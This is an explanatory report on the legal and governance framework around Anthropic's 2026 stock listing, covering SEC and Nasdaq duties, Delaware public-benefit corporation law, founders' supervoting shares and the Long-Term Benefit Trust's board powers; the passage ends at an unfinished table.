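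Nasdaq's board rules require more of a company like Anthropic. A majority of directors must normally be independent, meaning they don't work for the company or have close business ties to it. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose board nominees. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, must have at least three members, all independent and at least one with financial expertise. Newly listed companies can phase in these requirements over a year. As a "controlled company", Anthropic may skip several of them, but not the independent audit committee.

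A listed company must also hold an annual meeting, adopt a code of conduct and get shareholders' approval for certain share issues, such as a private sale, below the market price, of new shares equal to 20% or more of those outstanding. Anthropic might one day need such approval if it has to raise a great deal of money in a bad market.

A recent change to Nasdaq's rules gives the exchange discretion to delist a company's shares after the SEC has suspended trading in them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Capital Markets & Governance Insights* (2026). The change is unlikely to matter to Anthropic.

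### Duties after the listing

A listed company's main SEC filings include an annual report, Form 10-K, with audited accounts, and a shorter quarterly report, Form 10-Q, whose accounts need no full audit. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify both. Because Anthropic's prospectus already covered the third quarter of 2026, its first regular report will be the 10-K for 2026, due by 31 March 2027, and its first 10-Q is due in mid-May. Delaware separately requires a statement on the public benefit.

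A company must file Form 8-K, usually within four business days, to report events such as a major contract, a director's departure, a change of auditor or a serious cyberattack. The form has no specific heading for a failed safety test or a model that behaves dangerously, so Anthropic would have to decide whether to report these under the general heading for other important events.

The quarterly report may become optional. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to let companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead. Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Proposes to Ease Reporting Burden for Public Companies with Semiannual Reporting* notes that exchange listing standards may also have to change. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits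 and understated the harms.

Anthropic's own figures support the critics. According to Rijo, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. If a listed company reported only twice a year, its investors might not learn of such a swing until the annual report. Still, Anthropic may not want to switch to twice-yearly reporting even if the rule passes. Lowenstein Sandler warns that a company's need to raise capital could make switching harder, because the banks and accountants involved in a share sale want recent figures.

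A listed company's directors, senior officers and anyone with more than 10% of a class of its voting shares must disclose their holdings and trades on Forms 3, 4 and 5, in most cases within two business days of a trade. They must also give the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. Free Writings' *Foreign Issuers and Section 16 Reporting* (2026) explains that a law of December 2025 extended the disclosure duty to directors and officers of foreign companies from 18 March 2026, but not to their 10% holders. The law did not change the rules for Delaware companies like Anthropic.

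The ban on insider trading applies to everyone. An Anthropic engineer who learns that an unreleased model is far better than expected, or has failed its safety tests, may have to avoid trading the company's shares until the news is public. Executives who want to sell regularly can set up a trading plan in advance, but they must wait at least 90 days before the first sale. Executives must also report gifts of shares within two business days, so the public will be able to follow the donations if the Amodeis give away their own Anthropic shares to meet the 80% pledge.

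## Meeting Delaware's rules for a public-benefit corporation

The SEC and Nasdaq requirements for Anthropic were almost the same as those for an ordinary company. Its extra duties as a public-benefit corporation (PBC) come from eight short sections of the Delaware Code, numbered 361 to 368, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*. On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same company law as any other Delaware corporation.

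The earliest charter that Willison (2026) found, from 2021, already named a public benefit, so Anthropic had been a public-benefit corporation for about five years when it listed. Delaware law therefore required very little that was new, but the listing made it far easier for shareholders to sue the directors.

### The benefit in the charter

A PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC, and it must name at least one "specific" public benefit, though the statute sets no test of how specific. Almost any good cause qualifies, because the statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on some group of people, organisations, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, literary, medical and technological effects.

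In 2021 Anthropic undertook to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Its charter now refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity". The new wording makes it a little easier for directors to justify giving up revenue now, because it mentions the long term, but it also drops the only words that narrowed the kind of benefit. The law firm Cooley, in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), advises PBCs to state their purpose precisely, because a vague or aspirational one makes it harder for directors to show whose interests they considered.

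### One decision under both sets of rules

Delaware requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's named public benefit, but it doesn't weight or rank them.

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. The final tests show that the model is good at helping amateurs break into hospital computer systems, and the engineers need three months to fix it. Waiting would cost $3 billion in sales, and some of those customers would switch to competitors permanently.

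The board of an ordinary Delaware corporation could also wait, but only for the stockholders' benefit. Its directors may consider other groups only as a means to that benefit, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

Even under that restriction, the directors could record a forecast that an attack on a hospital would cost the company more than $3 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Judges seldom second-guess such a forecast from informed directors with no conflict of interest. But the directors could not record that they expected the stockholders to end up poorer and had decided to wait anyway. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect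 the site's community-minded culture. The court rejected a policy that openly put that culture ahead of the stockholders' financial interests.

A PBC's board can give either reason:

| Decision and the board's reason | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Public-benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, because an attack would cost the company more than the lost sales | Allowed | Allowed |
| Waits to protect the public, and expects stockholders to lose $3 billion for good | Breach of duty | Allowed |
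| Releases the model after weighing the danger to the public | Allowed, if no other law forbids it | Allowed, if no other law forbids it |
| Releases the model without considering the public at all | Allowed, if no other law forbids it | Breach of the balancing duty |

A PBC's board may therefore lose money for the public's benefit, but it may not ignore the public's interests. The board can use that freedom much more easily than anyone can enforce its duty to consider the public.

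### How the law protects directors

Section 365(b) protects a director whose decision was informed and disinterested, provided it was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That last condition is met if one sensible person could have approved the decision. A board that read the test results, heard how much a delay would cost and released the model would have the same protection as a board that waited.

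Owning the company's stock does not by itself stop a director from counting as "disinterested", unless it would create a conflict of interest at an ordinary corporation. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on Anthropic's board, and they can vote on a release that would raise the value of their own shares. The rule makes sense at an ordinary corporation, where a director who wants a higher share price wants what the stockholders want, but at a PBC the same shareholding gives a director a personal reason to favour the stockholders' interest over the other two.

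The statute also makes directors unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and such clauses are customary. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. Before 2020, a PBC had to write this protection into its charter, but it is now the default. If Anthropic's charter has the customary clause and no exception to this default, directors without a conflict would probably owe no damages even if they never considered the public, though a court could still order the company to change course.

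### The first court ruling

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. According to Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), the law firm that worked on Anthropic's IPO, no court had directly addressed the duties of a PBC's directors until Cook's ruling of 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States.

MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was running short. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million. In return they wanted the right to turn nearly $109 million of debt into shares. The two sides eventually agreed on a price of $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 that investors had paid in 2021. The conversion would cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

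MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the lenders. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, gave other bidders nine days to make an offer, and then accepted the lenders' deal. Stockholders with more than half of the shares had asked for a vote but did not get one. A group with nearly 30% sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

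When an ordinary corporation sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after the 1986 case that established it. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a board can't pursue price alone and also balance three interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained the difference using Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duty. A PBC's directors could have considered who the buyer was.

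Cook left open whether courts should still review a sale of control at a PBC more strictly than an everyday decision, and dismissed the MPower case under the section 365(b) protection. The stockholders had complained only about the search for a better deal, which concerns one of the three interests, and had not argued that the deal was "waste". The law firm Sidley explains in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) that waste requires the company to have received essentially nothing in exchange, and MPower had received money it badly needed. Because the claim against the directors failed, so did the claim that the lenders had helped them breach their duty.

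Late in the case, the stockholders argued that the committee had done no balancing, since the record showed none. Cook answered that the stockholders had to plead facts to support this, and that they could have requested the company's records before suing but hadn't. As Cooley points out, the directors won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the directors had shown that they had balanced.

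Cook wrote in the ruling that a plaintiff must plead that the directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Taken literally, that would protect a board that studied its profits closely but ignored the public, because the board would have informed itself about one of the three interests. Cook probably didn't mean this, since the fault in MPower's case was that the stockholders talked only about price. But a shareholder who wanted to sue Anthropic over a reckless release would have to argue against the literal reading. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could take a different view.

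The ruling would hurt a shareholder who sued over a delayed release, because a complaint about $3 billion in lost sales concerns only money. The MPower case failed for the same reason.

### The right to sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors don't owe a duty to someone just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Anthropic's named beneficiary is humanity, but nobody can sue to enforce the duty simply as a member of it. The hospital in the example could sue Anthropic for negligence, as it could any company, but not the directors for striking the wrong balance.

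Stockholders also need a minimum holding, which section 367 of the Delaware Code sets at 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company on a national stock exchange, the minimum is either that 2% or $2 million of stock at the market price on the day they sue, whichever is less. At the IPO price of $83 that Anthropic announced, the two figures were:

2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion

$2 million ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

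The second figure is far lower, so $2 million of stock is enough. Two per cent is the lower threshold only for companies worth less than $100 million, so the $2 million figure applies to nearly every sizeable listed PBC.

The $2 million alternative applies only to listed companies. At the Series G valuation, a plaintiff would have needed $7.6 billion of Anthropic's stock, and at the May valuation $19.3 billion. Very few investors could have sued alone, and those who could were unlikely to want a public fight with a company they had backed. When the shares were listed in November, the minimum fell to $2 million, a reduction by a factor of about 15,000.

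Shareholders may also combine their holdings to reach the minimum. At $83 a share, 241 people with 100 shares each, worth about $8,300 per person, would qualify. Fewer shares are needed when the price is higher, so about 20,600 would have been enough at the first day's close of just over $97. The minimum stops a small saver from suing alone, but it doesn't stop a pension fund or a lawyer who can find a few hundred clients.

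The minimum holding is still an additional hurdle, because Delaware sets none for derivative suits at ordinary corporations, according to OpenCasebook, a free collection of law-school textbooks. A derivative suit is one that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any damages go to the company. The usual conditions for such suits also apply to a PBC. The stockholder must have owned shares at the time of the decision being challenged, so someone who bought Anthropic stock after a dangerous release couldn't bring a derivative suit over it. The stockholder must also first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be pointless.

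A stockholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board records without owning $2 million of stock. After the MPower ruling, Cooley expects stockholders to request these records before they sue, and tells boards to assume that their minutes will be the main exhibit. It recommends that minutes show how directors weighed all three interests at the time. The advice is meant to protect directors, but it may also benefit the public, because a board must find out how a release would affect hospitals before it can record that in its minutes.

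### What Delaware required and what Anthropic added

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement on the public benefit at least once every two years. Under section 366 the statement has to cover:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the benefit and the interests of the people the company affects;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success;
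- an assessment of that success.

The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company assesses itself against them. Delaware law does not require the company to use an outside standard, hire an outside certifier or make the statement public, although its charter or bylaws may require any of these.

Anthropic published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* and promised a new one every year, which goes further than Delaware's minimum. The report has a foreword by Daniela Amodei and a closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its assessment is organised around five "pillars", which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists as goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

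These are goals for the whole world, and one company can do only so much about them. For example, the third pillar includes democracies keeping their lead in AI, which they could keep or lose however Anthropic behaved. Daniela Amodei acknowledges in the foreword that Anthropic directly controls the outcome only in some areas. The foreword also gives figures, such as more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found in widely used software with Claude's help. That count is the kind of objective fact the statute calls for, but it measures success only if the board decided beforehand how many flaws would be a good result, and the law leaves that decision to the board. Experts similarly told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements in general left the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society.

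The other formalities are light. A PBC must state that it is one on stock certificates, in the equivalent notices for shares without certificates, and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. It must also tell people who buy new shares from it, unless its name includes "PBC" or the sale is a registered public offering. Anthropic was exempt from this last requirement on both grounds.

| Matter | What Delaware required | What Anthropic chose |
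|---|---|---|
| Form of company | Nothing; an ordinary corporation may develop AI and list its shares | To be a PBC |
| Named benefit | At least one "specific" benefit in the charter | The wording about humanity |
| Benefit statement | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, in public |
| Outside check on the statement | None | A commentary from the Trust |
| Gifts of shares | None | 5% of its shares for a public-benefit fund |

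The gift is by far the largest of these choices. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published eight days before the S-1, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At the IPO valuation, 5% is worth about $75 billion. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI makes less secure.

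The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic says it chose this structure so that it can switch between different forms of giving. Anthropic also keeps control of the shares until the fund spends them or gives them away, so most of the cost of the $75 billion commitment to other shareholders lies in the future.

### A duty or a permission?

The balancing requirement puts little legal pressure on Anthropic's board. The people it is meant to benefit can't enforce it, the stockholders who can enforce it must meet a standard that is very forgiving to directors, and directors who breach it will probably pay nothing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

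Defenders of the PBC form can reply to this criticism that the form exists mainly to stop shareholders from forcing a willing board to put profit first. Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) concluded from the MPower case that a PBC board acting rationally, on good information and without conflicts of interest should have "significant protection and flexibility". The firm advises companies like Anthropic, so it has an interest in saying this, but the ruling supports its conclusion. Deference to boards lets a careful board turn down $3 billion, although it would also excuse a careless one.

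The reply is right about how the statute works, but the permission matters less in everyday business than it seems. An ordinary board could also delay the dangerous model if it gave a commercial reason, which is usually easy to find. The permission matters most when the money at stake is too large or too definite for a commercial reason to justify the decision, as with a takeover bid far above the company's estimated value, or with Anthropic's fund. Ordinary Delaware corporations may give only reasonable amounts to charity, and their directors would struggle to defend a $75 billion gift as good for stockholders. Anthropic's directors can defend it as part of the purpose in the company's charter.

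But this permission matters only if the board wants to use it. A board that cared only about growth could release the model, record that it had considered the hospitals, and have the same protection as before. How Anthropic uses its freedom therefore depends much more on who sits on its board than on the wording of section 365.

### Leaving the form

A PBC can also stop being one, and Delaware has made this easier. Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a PBC to get approval from two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to give up that status. An ordinary corporation needed the same share to become a PBC, down from the original 90% in 2013.

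The Delaware General Assembly's original act gave appraisal rights to stockholders who objected when their company became a PBC. These rights let a stockholder have a court decide what the shares are worth and make the company pay that amount in cash, so converting could be expensive for a company with many objectors.

In 2020 Delaware removed both the two-thirds vote and these special appraisal rights. A company can now become a public-benefit corporation, or stop being one, under the normal rule for changing a charter, which requires the board to propose the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes to approve it. The amendments made the form easier to adopt and easier to abandon. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, adopted it the following year.

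Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed roughly another 17% of the votes from other shareholders to give up PBC status. Under the current default of a majority, they could win the vote even if every other shareholder, including everyone who bought shares in the IPO, voted against them. A charter can set a higher threshold. If Anthropic's does not, the main obstacle is that the board has to propose the change first, and the Trust can elect a majority of the board.

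With the same default vote, Anthropic could rewrite the public benefit it has promised to serve while remaining a PBC. It has already changed that wording once, as a private company.

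## Deciding who controls the listed company

Before the listing, three groups elected Anthropic's seven directors. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked this out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* from the company's charter, as amended in September. Holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, private investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four.

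In practice, the Trust lost its majority on the board in May, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned. The trustees had not filled his seat by 7 October, which left the board with three directors from the Trust (Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis) and three from shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, while Anthropic prepared its IPO, he could therefore have decided any ordinary vote on which the two sides split evenly. Nothing suggests that the board did split this way.

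The Trust kept its four board seats after the listing, but the listing changed how the other three are filled. Private investors lost the seat that only they could fill. Stockholders with general voting rights now elect all three directors together, and the co-founders have 50.1% of those votes.

### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

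| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
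| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Stockholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose, mergers, and shareholder proposals.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together they own 28% of the company, but they hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the IPO, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, also received Class N shares.

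Most of these companies sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, and a supplier with votes could support directors who would buy more of its products. Class N prevents that, but the suppliers still have some power through their contracts. As Zinner points out, these govern when Anthropic can draw on the suppliers' financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. That isn't evidence that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

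A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to pension funds, the shares would gain votes, and every other Class A holder would have a smaller part of the total. The founders would still have 50.1%, because the number of votes on their single share rises with the number of Class A shares:

votes on the Class F share = Class A votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

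That is about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 Class A shares, however many Anthropic issues.

### How seven founders cast one vote

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes while the company was private. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders. By late September, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the 50.1%, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which traced the design to the data company Palantir. Palantir's founders have just under half the votes through a similar special class of shares.

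The founders needed an unusual kind of share because they owned so little of the company. Dario Amodei held only about 2%, one of the smallest stakes for a founder and chief executive at an IPO in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Many technology companies give their founders ten votes a share, but that would still have left Amodei with well under a fifth of the votes.

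Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, which were about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven founders together own about 10%.

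*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names the two Amodeis, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan as the Founder LLC's initial members. A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. With all seven in place, four can cast the whole 50.1%, and the other three can't vote their portion separately.

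Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish everything it spends on lobbying. Holders of 60% of the Class A votes support the proposal, and the Founder LLC opposes it. If every share votes, the result is:

For: 60% × 49.9% = 29.9%

Against: (40% × 49.9%) + 50.1% = 70.1%

The proposal fails by a wide margin, and it would still fail, by 50.1% to 49.9%, if every Class A holder supported it. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

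The founders would also be more isolated than the 60% suggests, because their own shares carry at least a tenth of the Class A votes and they would presumably cast those against the proposal. For the total to reach 60%, at least two-thirds of the other Class A votes would have to be in favour. Low turnout would strengthen the founders further, because the number of Class F votes depends on all existing Class A shares, not just those voted. If holders of only 70% of Class A shares voted, the Founder LLC would have about 59% of the votes cast.

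Now suppose that three founders support the lobbying proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. No majority can agree on how to vote the Class F share, so its votes follow the split among Class A holders:

For: (60% × 49.9%) + (60% × 50.1%) = 60%

Against: (40% × 49.9%) + (40% × 50.1%) = 40%

This time the proposal passes, and the public shareholders have in effect decided it. The rule stops a quarrel among the founders from paralysing the company and gives them a strong reason to settle their differences in private. But seven people voting yes or no can't deadlock unless someone abstains, so when the founders split 4–3, the four in the majority decide, even though together they own less than 6% of Anthropic.

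That number could fall. The Class F share has no fixed expiry date and ends only once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. With three left, two of them could outvote every other shareholder.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. At first the trustees could elect only a minority of directors, and the number they could elect rose in stages. They have had the right to elect four since February 2026, the month of the Series G.

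That right matters because a board hires and fires the chief executive. If the Trust's four directors agreed, they could dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders' 50.1% wouldn't stop them. The Class F share has no vote in electing the Trust's directors. However, Zinner notes that the Trust's choice for one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval never came and the seat stayed empty, the board would again split three and three.

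The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's report on the filing. They elect directors and give advice, but they don't approve new models. The directors they elect owe the company the same legal duties as any other director and don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

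OpenAI's arrangements for control are more direct than Anthropic's. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A Foundation committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic leave such decisions to its board.

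The September charter, as loops describes it, entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but it doesn't give them the power to veto these events.

### Who the trustees are

The Trust has five places, and four had occupants when Anthropic filed its final prospectus:

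- **Neil "Buddy" Shah**, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was formerly a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- **Richard Fontaine**, once a foreign-policy adviser to Senator John McCain, leads a think tank called the Center for a New American Security.
- **Ben Bernanke**, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- **Christopher Stubbs**, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

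The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last a year, and the trustees can renew them without limit. They can presumably remove a trustee by letting their term expire.

Of the four trustees in October 2025, only Shah and Fontaine remained a year later. The Information reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August, which reduced the Trust to three members. If the rule counts only trustees in office, two people could then have chosen the next trustee, and the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

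Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either protect the mission or raise doubts about the Trust's independence. Shah is the only one of those first trustees still serving, so the founders' direct influence has presumably weakened, but only the existing trustees vote on new ones.

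Another complaint is about the trustees' expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four built a career in it. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who did, left the Trust in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

Still, Mowshowitz's objection is weaker because the trustees don't have to judge models themselves. Their main job is to find directors who can understand a technical warning and stand up to a chief executive, and a former central banker may be good at that. The lack of a specialist matters more when the directors disagree about whether a warning is serious, because the trustees would then have to decide whom to believe.

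### Overruling the Trust

From the beginning, critics worried more about who could overrule the Trust than about who served on it. Anthropic had said that "failsafe" provisions allowed changes to the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities of stockholders agreed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post based on a copy of the charter its author obtained from the State of Delaware, reported the voting thresholds for changing the Trust's terms. These details did not resolve the author's main concerns.

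In October, loops examined the newer charter and found nothing that would let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent as well as large majorities of several classes. Anthropic had said that such a failsafe existed, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October as Exhibit 99.1 to the registration statement. The founders' agreement is Exhibit 99.2, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The complaint that the Trust's terms were secret was fair for three years but is now out of date. Investors had more than three weeks to read both documents before trading began. Loops had also asked for the private shareholders' voting agreement. It is not among the exhibits Rijo describes,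 but agreements of that kind usually end when a company lists.

The argument continued after the filing was published because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can still overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The employees would act through their Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and can be voted only on limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares.

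This changes the main source of danger to the Trust, which before the listing was investors. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on how Anthropic's investors could veto its safety mission, in a story that covered *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Fortune counted only three for-profit companies that had ever given a guardian of their mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, later accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism.

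Outside investors are now a much smaller threat to the Trust, because they can't win a general vote. The founders and their staff, whom the Trust is supposed to oversee, can overrule it.

OpenAI's crisis shows why Anthropic's employees might not be much of a check on the founders. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. OpenAI's employees had no special votes and could only threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees also have a formal role, and their managers report to the founders. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, a similar revolt could succeed by a lawful vote.

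One case is not much evidence, and Anthropic's employees might side with the Trust if the founders were plainly reckless. Requiring the employees' agreement also makes it harder to override the Trust than if the founders could do it alone. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree. That is true when the parties want different things, but the founders and employees will often want the same thing, which makes the Trust's protection much weaker.

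The Trust has more power over the company's public-benefit status, because stockholders can't vote to drop it unless the board first proposes the change. The Trust's directors can block the proposal if all four seats are filled and all four directors vote against it. If the board split three to three, the result would depend on whether the listed company had kept the chief executive's casting vote.

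### A controlled company

Nasdaq relaxes its rules for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and executives may sit on its nominating and pay committees. The reasoning is that a majority holder will get its way regardless, so independent committees would be a formality.

A Reuters story published by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes Anthropic's status to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic created the Trust as an independent check on the company, but the Trust's power now, rather oddly, exempts the company from some of Nasdaq's independence rules.

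Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating and governance committee. The committee helps choose candidates for the board, and the Founder LLC, of which she is a member, then has a majority of the votes for three of the seats. The trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. Because she learns the name in advance, she can object to it privately, though the notice gives her no veto.

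Anthropic has kept some independent oversight. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up a safety and risk committee. The Trust chose all three, so that oversight depends heavily on the trustees' judgment.

### Why give the founders control?

Anthropic wrote in its filing that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Any company could be expected to praise its founders, but there is a stronger argument for making them stewards. A fund that buys Anthropic shares to hold for a year has little reason to accept a costly delay whose benefits may come ten years later or go to people who own no shares. If such funds could replace the directors, the directors' legal freedom to balance profit against other interests would soon have little practical effect.

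The Class F share prevents a bidder from buying Anthropic against the founders' wishes, because a merger needs a majority of the votes. It also prevents an activist fund from replacing three directors by winning over the other shareholders. Popular AI is wary of the structure but accepts that it could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

Although the structure removes the threat of dismissal, investors can still sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the money it needs for chips, whoever has the votes.

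Supporters also point to the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. At the IPO price, the sums for one founder are:

240 million shares × $83 = $19.9 billion

80% to give away = $15.9 billion

20% to keep = $4.0 billion

Together, the seven founders would give away about $112 billion. People who plan to give away most of their fortune have less to gain personally from a reckless release, and the pledges are good evidence that these founders are not mainly trying to get rich. But they still have reasons to care about the share price. The $4 billion each would keep is still a very large fortune, and a founder who wants to fund medical research has a charitable reason to want the other $16 billion to grow.

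The pledges also help explain the design. With ordinary high-vote stock, founders lose votes as they give shares away. The Class F share avoids this, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in the controlling vote. On 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million. As founders give away their stock, control of the company will rest with people who have less and less of their own wealth in it.

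The founders may keep the ordinary Class A votes on shares they give away. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares held by two charities. The charities can't take those votes back. If the founders attach the same condition to later gifts, they would keep the votes on those shares too.

### The record of companies with unequal votes

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents US pension funds and other big shareholders, wants every share to carry one vote. It asks companies that list without this to adopt it within seven years of their IPO. Anthropic's Class F share could last for decades, because it depends on how long three founders choose to stay.

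Many companies have ignored the objection. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all US IPOs that year, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Ritter's figures on returns seem to favour the founders:

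| Technology IPOs since 1980 | Return over three years, against comparable stocks |
|---|---|
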